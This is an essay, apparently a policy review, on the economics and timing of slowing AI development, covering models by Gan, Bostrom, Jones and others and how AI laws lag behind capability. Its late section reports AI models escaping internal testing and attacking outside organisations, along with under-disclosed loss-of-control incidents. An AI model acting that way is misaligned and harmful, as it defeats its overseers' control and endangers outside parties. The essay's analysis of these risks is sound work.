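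### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Gan does use the model to find something that can't be read directly from the model's inputs, which is how productive safety research must be before a government can promise two things at once. The first is that the hazard in any month won't exceed a set limit. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

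Both promises come from the AI Futures Project's proposals. The project suggests, for example, capping existential risk at 1% per company per month, and it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, which is very lax by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project calls its own 1% "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

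Even so, it would be hard to stay under the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times. If all of the developer's compute went to safety research, at the productivity Gan fitted, each halving would take 2.9 months and the work would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the fitted value, the work would miss the deadline.

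No policy can get around this limit, because the calculation already lets the developer do only safety research for the whole period, while a real policy must leave some compute for building the models. Gan's candidate policy is learn-then-replay. For a year, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and its capability stays the same. It then follows its original development path exactly, 12 months late.

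This works because compute quadruples during the year of learning. Following the original path takes the same amount of research compute as before, but that is now an eighth of the total instead of half. The other seven eighths can stay in safety research, so the developer learns almost as fast while building stronger models as it did when it wasn't building them. Under this policy, the developer can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value.

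Most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step hazard. The 0.57 figure includes only the danger of having the final model. A developer advancing at the original pace also faces the step hazard of the last steps, which is equally large in Gan's scenario, so it needs one more halving. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between the two values.

Ordinary safety research removes about 4.8% of later hazard a month at 0.57 of the fitted value, and about 5.8% at 0.69. A government would need evidence that research is at least this productive before making both promises. If it made them anyway and research turned out to be half as productive as the fitted value, the simple rule Gan simulates for enforcing the ceiling would delay development by about 33 months, far beyond the deadline.

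Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe with productivity at 0.69, and 2% at the full fitted productivity. A developer whose hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 per month for all 30 months would run a 77% risk. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard is far below the ceiling until near the end.

The thresholds change fairly little when the takeoff period is longer. With 36 months at full speed, Gan gets 0.50 and 0.59. The thresholds are more sensitive to the lead over the closest rival. If the government could delay for only six months, the same formulas would give about 0.72 for any policy and 0.91 for learn-then-replay.

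This version of learn-then-replay also unrealistically assumes that the developer's compute keeps doubling every six months while customers get nothing until month 30. A company with no revenue for two and a half years could hardly pay for that without a government or very patient investors. If compute stayed flat during the year of learning and then resumed its usual growth, the replay would need half the compute for capability research, and the threshold would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78. Growing compute therefore makes the policy considerably easier, but a developer whose safety research was as productive as Gan assumes could keep both promises without that year's growth.

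### When the full-speed risk is lower

Many people would reject the 75% before looking at anything else. Gan cites a 25% estimate of an AI takeover by 2100 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These answer somewhat different questions, but they do suggest that 75% is at the pessimistic end. Gan therefore reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5%, keeping the assumption that the one-year pause removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard. That assumption also fixes how much the pause would achieve in each case:

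| Risk at full speed | Matching ceiling, per month | Risk after the one-year pause | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 40% | 35 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 10% | 15 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 3.8% | 6.2 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 1.9% | 3.1 |

The productivity thresholds are 0.57 and 0.69 in every row because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the assumed risk, so their constancy doesn't show that the result is robust. The final model's risk is always about 57 times the ceiling, and researchers always have to halve it the same number of times. A government that believed in a 25% risk and kept the ceiling at 0.0492 would have a much easier job. Gan does not study that case, but by the same formula the government could keep both promises only if productivity were at least about 0.35 of the fitted value, down from 0.57.

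The starting risk does affect how much a slowdown achieves. Someone who accepts everything in the model except its 75% starting risk can still think a year's pause removes more than 60% of the risk. But if they start at 5%, that reduction is about three percentage points, and other uses of the same political effort could more easily compete with it.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Gan tested how the result depends on the safety technology by changing one feature at a time while holding the full-speed risk at 75%. The following table shows the results for a year-long pause in which the research compute moves to safety. This pause does better than the one in the worked example because safety research goes about twice as fast and compute keeps growing.

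| Version of the model | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.8 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 20.8 |
| Half of safety knowledge carries over to the strongest models | 41.9 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 48.7 |
| State hazard continues after the takeoff period | 55.5 |

The pause still helps in every version of the model. But every version assumes that safety research is at least somewhat useful, and none includes a rival or a company that breaks the rules.

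The assumption that knowledge carries over matters most for the ceiling and the deadline. If half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the last ones, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07 times the fitted value instead of 0.69, so it fails even if research is as productive as Gan supposes. Amodei's comparison of 2023 models to bacteria suggests that knowledge can become badly outdated. But Gan's pause begins with AI that can already do all of a software engineer's work, and studying it would probably teach researchers far more about its successors. The best time to pause during the takeoff period depends heavily on how much knowledge carries over and on whether stronger models make safety research more productive.

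Gan's baseline counts danger only until AI beats the top human experts. The AI Futures Project's 75% covers only the same period. One could defend the cut-off by arguing that such an AI, if people still controlled it, could help align later AIs. The table shows that the pause does about equally well when the danger continues, but in that version safety research also continues and the hazard falls toward zero. A hazard that never fell would eventually make a catastrophe certain with or without a pause, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

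Rivals appear in the model only through the deadline. The model doesn't account for how careful a rival would be after overtaking the developer, although that could easily matter more than anything the developer learned during its pause. Gan covers races between companies and agreements between countries in separate papers. The 12-month figure is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at only four to eight months, and reaches a year by arguing that China copies American models and methods and would slow down too if there were nothing new to copy.

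In the model, the developer also complies, and the government can see the hazard. In reality, assessors would have to estimate the hazard, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press them for favourable numbers. A rule that fixes shares of compute is easier to check, although inspectors may still struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

Gan's model probably understates the value of slowing down, because its developer always goes on to the most capable AI, whatever it discovers on the way. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes between using time to reduce a technology's harms and using it to find out how harmful the technology is. Gan's model includes only the first. If a year of research showed that the next models could not be made safe, people might stop, and the pause would have prevented a catastrophe without producing any new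 safety methods.

In the model, safety knowledge lowers the risk, and a slowdown is only one way to get more of it. The developer can also move compute from serving customers to safety research and leave capability research alone, an option Gan examines in the companion paper.

### What if speed itself is dangerous?

Gan assumes that a given improvement in capability carries the same step hazard whether it takes a week or a year. Many advocates of a slowdown would disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks humans would more likely than not lose control in the present race, partly because progress would be too fast, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

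Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how to put this idea into a model. They let the monthly hazard from new technology rise with speed raised to some power, here called the speed exponent. The total step hazard of crossing a given range of capability is then proportional to

speed^(speed exponent − 1)

With an exponent of 1, which Gan assumes, speed doesn't affect the total step hazard. With an exponent of 2, halving the speed halves the total. With an exponent below 1, slowing down increases it.

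The table applies this to Gan's scenario to show what it would take for a slowdown to help even if nobody learned anything extra. It starts from a 75% risk and halves the speed at every level of capability. Gan assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is step hazard, but the last column uses 90%.

| Speed exponent | Risk at half speed if half the hazard is step hazard | Risk at half speed if 90% is step hazard |
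|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 78% |
| 2 | 82% | 59% |
| 3 | 79% | 45% |

With Gan's even split, going at half speed raises the risk in all three rows, because doubling the time spent with dangerous models adds more risk than the slower steps remove. A small reduction in speed, with no extra learning, lowers the risk only if the speed exponent is greater than 1 divided by the share of the danger that is step hazard. The exponent must be above 2 for an even split, but only above 1.11 if 90% of the danger is step hazard. The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. If that is right, an exponent slightly above 1 would be enough for a small slowdown to lower the risk even without extra learning.

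There are decent reasons to expect an exponent above 1. A company has a limited number of people who can examine a new model or notice that something has gone wrong, so if new models arrive twice as often, each gets half as much of their attention. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need emergency plans for training runs that produce a more capable model than anyone expected, and companies would have less time to carry out such plans if the next run had already begun. But some safeguards cost the same however much activity they cover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which covers many biological experiments as easily as one. A system that watches all of a company's AI agents might be similar. Neither paper estimates the exponent for AI, and it could well change during the takeoff period as humans fall further behind the systems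 they are checking.

An exponent above 1 would strengthen the case for slower progress, but not for every kind of pause. A developer that waits a year and then follows its original path crosses each level at the original speed, so its step hazard falls only because of what it learned while waiting. If it uses the year's extra compute to catch up, it crosses the later levels faster than on its original path, and the small benefit Gan found from a pause in which the developer learns nothing could turn into a loss.

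## When is a delay worth its cost?

The risks calculated from Gan's model include only one cost of a pause, the extra exposure to existing AI. People also lose something when better AI arrives later: income, useful products and, if the hopes for AI medicine are right, a great many lives. A government deciding how long to hold AI back should keep waiting while the monthly fall in the risk of catastrophe is worth more than the monthly cost of waiting. In symbols, it should wait while

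Δp × V > C

where Δp is how much another month of waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe, V is the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and C is the cost of a month's delay. If a month lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, waiting pays as long as the month costs less than 0.5% of V.

As the easy discoveries run out, Δp tends to shrink until another month of delay is no longer worthwhile. Because the rule covers only the next month, following it can end a delay too soon if research is about to become more productive. People disagree most about V, which is vastly larger if future generations count than if only people now alive do.

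### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the effects on people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI companies often do. The patient may die on the operating table, and a better surgeon may become available later, but each week of waiting is also risky. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that pursued the goals people intended could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

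His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If superintelligence gave everyone that death rate for good, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching now therefore raises life expectancy if

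(1 − probability that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any probability below 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, although people could launch later, when it is safer.

Bostrom's next model therefore asks when to launch. Each year before the launch, 2.5% (1/40) of the people still alive die, and safety research cuts the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

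(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year. Then r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the best risk to launch at is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. Research takes 9.4 years to bring the risk down to that level. Waiting that long raises the average person's expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. At that point, another year of research would add about 27 years by lowering the risk, but the chance of dying before the launch would take away just as much.

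The same formula gives very different answers at other rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in a starting risk of 50% | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Long delays make sense only when safety research moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is very high. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the research is soon finished and a long delay is unnecessary.

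Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. Most people die in old age, so fewer will die in the next few years than that rate implies. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. With a rate of 0.76% in the formula, the optimal risk at launch in the worked example falls from 19% to about 6%. The wait grows from nine years to between 15 and 20, allowing for the higher death rate of people now alive as they age.

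Bostrom adds several refinements, some of which favor a later launch and others an earlier one. People who care less about the distant future gain less from centuries of extra life, so they should usually prefer a later launch. People who would not risk their remaining years for a chance of many more should usually prefer this too. If life after the launch would be much better than life today, the best date is earlier. The old, the ill and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight would justify a shorter delay.

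### Why Bostrom would pause late

The calculation so far assumes that safety research is equally productive every year. Like Amodei, Bostrom thinks researchers achieve more with stronger models. He expects a burst of progress after a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists but before it is widely used. He divides the time after such a system exists into four stages. The last column applies the simple launch formula, with Bostrom's death rate, to the rates of progress in his scenarios.

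| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Waiting pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | Weeks to months | 70% | 2% |
| Fast progress | About a year | 25% | 8% |
| Slower progress | Several years | 5% in some scenarios, 10% in others | 32% at the 5% rate |
| Very slow progress | Indefinite | 2% | 54% |

Suppose the first stage lasts three months, the second lasts a year, and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls to 37% after the first stage and 28% after the second. Since 28% is below the 32% needed to justify waiting in the third stage, the pause should end after 15 months. With a starting risk of 5%, it should end after three months. In Bostrom's full version, which includes the refinements above, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years.

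A month's delay in the first stage after the system exists removes 9.5% of the remaining risk, compared with about 0.4% for a month's delay before it exists, if research in that earlier period cuts the risk by 5% a year. In Bostrom's model, the best plan is therefore often to speed up the early period and pause once the system exists, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where the system would normally be five years away, the best plan is to launch it after only 1.3 years, including the pause.

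He also considers a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is. The developer starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so the average is 50%. It then runs tests that the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Passing one test straight away would lower the average risk to about 20%, and failing it would raise the average to about 80%. The developer does better by launching soon after good results and waiting after bad ones than by fixing any date in advance. This is a strong argument against promising a pause of exactly six months or two years, although responding to test results helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

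The obvious weakness of Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause is that somebody has to stop when the prize is largest and rivals are probably closest. He likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, but notes that any lead is now only a few months. If developers hurried and then failed to pause, the world would face the higher risk of an early launch without the safety gains meant to justify it. Bostrom doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy.

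### Who counts, and who decides?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out future people, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. Bostrom says openly that he has left them for a later analysis. Häggström regards this as a way to deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion, since superintelligence might arrive before that analysis does.

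Häggström also thinks the calculation ignores what living people want. He argues that most would refuse to risk an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, even if the risk were only 1%. Bostrom's model does not require their consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. This objection would stand even if Bostrom's arithmetic were perfect, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

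In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse counting only living people as a complete view of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, so its implications are worth working out. He adds that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That's true, but someone can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

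Other critics have used the 97% figure to argue against Bostrom. In a footnote, he allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could rebuild.

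Bostrom answers that his simplest model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what it leaves out, such as people's reluctance to risk the years they already have. He also suggests that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that a lottery that gives everyone the same chance still leaves the winners and losers with very unequal lives.

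The first answer is fair, but it doesn't resolve the problem, because the later models also accept large risks. In the example above, the developer launches at a risk of 18.6%, and the equivalent deal would kill about 1.5 billion people. The difference between killing and allowing a risk probably doesn't justify treating the two cases so differently, particularly when the people taking the risk are building the machine.

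Some critics also say Bostrom gives too little attention to ordinary medicine. He models a fall in death rates before the launch and finds that it lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically at his usual discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. In the worked example, medicine that raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 without superintelligence would lengthen the best wait from about nine years to 15.

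### When future generations count

If a catastrophe would also prevent everyone who might live later from existing, V becomes enormous. The deaths of people now alive still matter, but they are a tiny part of the calculation. The main reason not to wait forever is then that something else might destroy humanity first, such as a war or an engineered disease. Bostrom's paper credits Damon Binder with a simple model of this trade-off. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the best risk to launch at is

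b / (b + r)

where b is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

With the same 50% starting risk and 10% yearly fall, the best plan if b is 0.1% is to wait about 38 years, until the risk of launching is down to 0.9%. If b is 1%, the best plan is to wait about 17 years and launch at a risk of 8.7%. Nobody knows b well, and it could rise during the wait as other technologies become more dangerous.

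A compromise between the interests of present and future people gets much of the benefit of a longer delay. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of the life expectancy they could get from the best-timed launch, for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the worked example, they could then wait about 20 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk of launching from 18.6% to 6.3%. So the case for a short delay depends on people caring hardly at all about the future.

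### Early or late in the takeoff period

Bostrom's pause comes just before the launch, while Gan's model usually favours a pause right at the start of the takeoff period. In Gan's version of the stopping rule, another month of waiting lowers the cumulative hazard by

(safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − state hazard of the current model

A month's delay is more useful early in the takeoff period, when nearly all of the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly harmless. Later, new knowledge has less danger left to reduce, and the developer has to spend the month with a much more dangerous model.

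The table applies Gan's formula to a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its compute from capability research to safety. After the pause, the developer follows its original path a year late. Without a pause, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the risk is 75%.

| Month in which the pause starts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 6 | 19% |
| 12 | 31% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 16 | 63% |
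| 17 | 81% |

Waiting half a year at the start loses only four percentage points, but waiting from month 15 to month 17 loses more than 30. The pause starts to do harm at month 16.7. That point comes at month 15.9 if the developer leaves safety research at its usual share of compute, and at month 14.8 if it gives all of its compute to customers during the pause.

Much of the apparent contradiction between these results and Bostrom's comes from what happens to the AI during the pause. Gan assumes that the developer keeps using its latest AI, whereas Bostrom assumes that the developer holds the new system back and that it poses no danger in the meantime. If Gan's developer could lock its AI away securely enough that it posed no danger for the year, a pause at month 17 would lower the risk to 55% instead of raising it to 81%. Starting the pause at month 0 would still be much better, as long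 as research was equally productive throughout.

Gan also tests what happens when it isn't, and when some early knowledge doesn't apply to later models.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
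| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting brings a real benefit only when both conditions hold, and even then the benefit is just three points. A developer that isn't sure when to pause should probably err on the early side, since pausing somewhat too early does little harm in any of these cases and pausing too late can be disastrous. Bostrom's assumptions favour a late pause far more. Research that removes 70% of the risk a year is about 23 times as productive, on the scale both models use, as research that removes 5%. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is therefore about how much better the last models are for safety research than the ones before them, which neither paper has measured.

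A limit on the monthly hazard narrows the choice further. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, a limit of 0.15 a month, about three times the one in Gan's main example, means the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Any earlier, and too much of the knowledge has faded by the time the developer reaches the last models; any later, and the developer has already broken the limit. The best permitted start, month 13.5, lowers the risk by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 if the developer could choose any date.

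### A pause or a lower speed limit

In practice, nobody would know which month of the takeoff period they were in. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends going slowly through what he calls the critical window, the range of capability in which preparation achieves most because dangerous systems are close but do not yet exist.

Suppose AI will reach the window in 24 months and cross it in six. A six-month pause today delays its arrival to month 30, but the crossing still takes six months. If developers instead continue at normal speed until month 24 and then halve it, the crossing takes 12 months. AI leaves the window in month 36 under both plans, but the second gives researchers twice as long with the most useful models.

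Like Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposal, this is a stronger argument against a short pause long before the danger than against starting early and continuing. Since nobody can see exactly where the window begins, felipecalerof would start slowing down before AI reaches it, then tighten or loosen the limit as evidence comes in. A complete stop well before the window would also prevent people from finding out where it is. He admits that staying in the window longer is risky too, because it gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model and other developers more time to copy it. The extra time could do harm if nobody used it to prepare.

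Slowing down early also protects against the leading developer failing to stop in time. A pause just before the danger may be the most productive, but it requires a correct forecast and a quick decision. If capability jumps past the window for that pause in a single training run, a developer that planned to slow down later will miss its chance.

### What customers give up

Gan also estimates a loss from delay that doesn't depend on people living to 1,400. Under learn-then-replay, where a developer spends a year on safety and then follows its original path, customers get worse AI for longer and have less compute to run it on. In the strictest version, which gives all spare compute to safety research until the takeoff period ends, they lose all the value they would have received in the first two years and 13% of the value over five years. The five-year percentage is smaller because the model's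 services become far more valuable towards the end.

A less strict version spends seven and a half months learning, then gives 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose about half of the services they would have received in the first two years, and 4.1% over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8% under this version and 2% under the strict one.

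Under the strict version, customers lose about nine more percentage points of five years' services, and the risk of catastrophe falls by six points. Gan doesn't convert one into the other, but a rough conversion is easy. Lowering the risk by six points preserves, in expectation, 6% of everything customers would otherwise enjoy after the takeoff period, for as long as that lasts. If those later benefits are worth more than about one and a half times the first five years' services, the strict version is better, even if the loss of AI services is the only harm a catastrophe does. A politician who faces an election in two years may give those later benefits less weight and disagree.

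### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists have studied the same choice on a larger scale. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should go on with rapid AI progress that makes it richer but could cause human extinction, and when it should stop. In the basic model, AI adds a constant amount to growth and carries a constant yearly risk, both of which end when society stops using it. Society should continue while

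yearly growth > yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the last term counts how many years' consumption a year of life is worth. That number rises as people get richer, because a bit more consumption matters less to somebody who already has plenty, while death costs them more.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people now value a year of life at six years' consumption. The growth is worth the risk until they value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should run the AI for 40 years and then stop. They would be 55 times as rich if they survived, but the chance of extinction over that time would be 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would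 have taken a risk of about 4%.

The right answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines as people get richer, and on whether AI lengthens lives. Bostrom notes that the society in Jones's model tolerates much more risk when AI also reduces mortality, because it is then risking lives to save lives rather than to gain goods.

Two assumptions of Jones's basic model in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) are poorly suited to evaluating a slowdown. First, the yearly risk stays the same however long people prepare, so a pause for safety research could never be worthwhile. Houlden's extension of the model adds safety progress during a pause. The original code for the extension missed some of the best solutions, but after a correction in August 2025, it showed that pausing is optimal in some cases. Second, Jones's model treats stopping as perfectly safe, which it isn't if dangerous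 AI is already in use or other technologies threaten humanity.

### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner differ from much of the earlier literature on that second assumption. They assume society already has dangerous technology, so halting technological progress isn't safe. Faster growth gets humanity through the dangerous levels of technology sooner, and it can also make people care more about safety because it makes them richer.

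*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes earlier work linking wealth to safety. As a society gets richer, another luxury adds less to people's lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. People therefore spend more on safety, even if growth suffers. The risk of catastrophe may rise at first, as dangerous technologies arrive, and later fall as people pay for protection. Faster growth makes both the rise and the fall happen sooner.

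Suppose the dangerous period lasts until people are eight times as rich as today, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. At 2% annual growth, the period lasts 105 years and the total risk is 19%. At 4%, it lasts 53 years and the total risk is 10%.

Goff (2025) points out that acceleration may increase the danger in the short term and shorten civilisation's life expectancy, even as it improves the odds of long-run survival. Someone who cares mainly about the next twenty years could therefore reasonably reject a speed-up, even if someone who cares about the next thousand years would welcome it.

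All of this depends on danger building up with time, as state hazard does. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that permanent stagnation could avoid the most dangerous experiments altogether, while faster growth leaves the total risk from those experiments unchanged if it only brings them forward. Their conclusion that some growth is safer than none still holds if existing technology carries any risk. But it applies to technology as a whole and gives little guidance on how fast one especially dangerous technology should advance.

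The argument for speed fits AI badly in other ways too. A society that grows richer over a century has time to change its laws and priorities, while Gan's takeoff period lasts 18 months. The companies that decide how much to spend on safety would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they may spend too little even when everyone else would gladly pay for more. Slowing only frontier AI would leave most other growth in place, including work on vaccines and secure computers, though people would lose whatever help stronger AI could have given.

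The conclusion of the example above can easily change if we add one dangerous transition. If moving to superintelligence carries a 20% risk at either speed, the total risk is 35% with slow growth and 28% with fast growth, so fast growth is still safer. But fast growth also halves the time for preparation. If that raises the risk of the transition itself from 20% to more than about 28%, slow growth is safer, even though it means another half-century of exposure to every other danger.

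## Would governments and other institutions use the extra time?

Slower AI capability growth would give safety researchers more time, and it would also give governments longer to understand new AI systems, write rules for them and hire people able to enforce the rules. Congress can spend several years on a law. In that time, Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

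Before a government can control a new danger, somebody has to notice the harm, and politicians then have to agree on a response, pass a law, staff an agency and enforce the rules. Most of these steps can't start until the previous one ends, so the delays add up. If each of the five took six months, the response would arrive after two and a half years. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would by then complete tasks about 300 times as long.

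Legislating earlier is risky too. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thinks a fixed list of safety requirements could easily direct 95% of a company's compliance work to rules that hardly matter, while omitting some of the biggest risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei considered the risks clear enough to justify compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

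At that point he was asking for faster government rather than slower AI. But if a government needs good evidence before it can write good rules, it has only the time between the first clear evidence and the danger to write them. Slower capability growth lengthens that time if the slowdown starts before the danger arrives.

### How long four AI laws took

The table sets the progress of four laws against METR's time horizons.

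| Law | Proposed | Approved | In force | Growth in time horizon from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | About 50-fold |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 6-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 35-fold |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Early 2026 or before | July 2026 | January 2027 | At least 5-fold |

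The growth figures are rough. They start from METR's estimates of about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, although METR used harder tasks for the second estimate. They also rely on assumed doubling times of seven months before March 2025 and 3.6 months after November 2026.

The EU was by far the slowest. Its AI Act took 39 months to come into force, and the European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for another 24 months. Over those 63 months, time horizons grew more than a thousandfold. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made them a priority, so a quicker law would probably have left them out.

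California enacted SB 53 in less than a year, but it was the state's second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*, SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue over any violation, whereas SB 53 allows penalties only for particular failures, such as not publishing or not following a safety framework. California took almost two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to enact the weaker law.

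The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require fairly little of developers. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (McGuireWoods, 2025). New York will require reports within 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, but only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

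These cases support the claim that institutions lag behind AI, but the length of the lag can vary. A legislature can pass a law within a year if the law requires little, and part of the EU's delay was a grace period that lawmakers chose. Someone who wants to give institutions more time should therefore explain why those institutions wouldn't simply take longer to act.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

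The response to the Hugging Face break-in was quicker, because officials could use powers they already had. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced the incident. METR's trend implies that time horizons roughly doubled in that time. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53.

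Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Filing a suit only starts enforcement, and a contested case could last for several more generations of models.

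The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. By October it had requested information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during internal testing. After more than five years of work, the EU's law may not cover one of the most worrying AI incidents so far, and more time would help only if lawmakers used it to close that gap.

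Noticing the harm was also a problem. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Even visible warnings are easy to dismiss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) says that companies often treat signs of lost control in their products as "glitches". A slower pace gives people more time to see a pattern in such incidents, but only if somebody reports them.

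SB 53, California's AI safety law, was meant to make companies more open. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

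### Where the pressure to regulate gets lost

In June 2026 WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, tried to map the whole path from stronger AI to regulation. A system dynamics model tracks quantities that build up or drain away over time and affect one another. This one has four main feedback loops:

- Stronger AI provides better research tools and attracts investment, which make AI stronger still.
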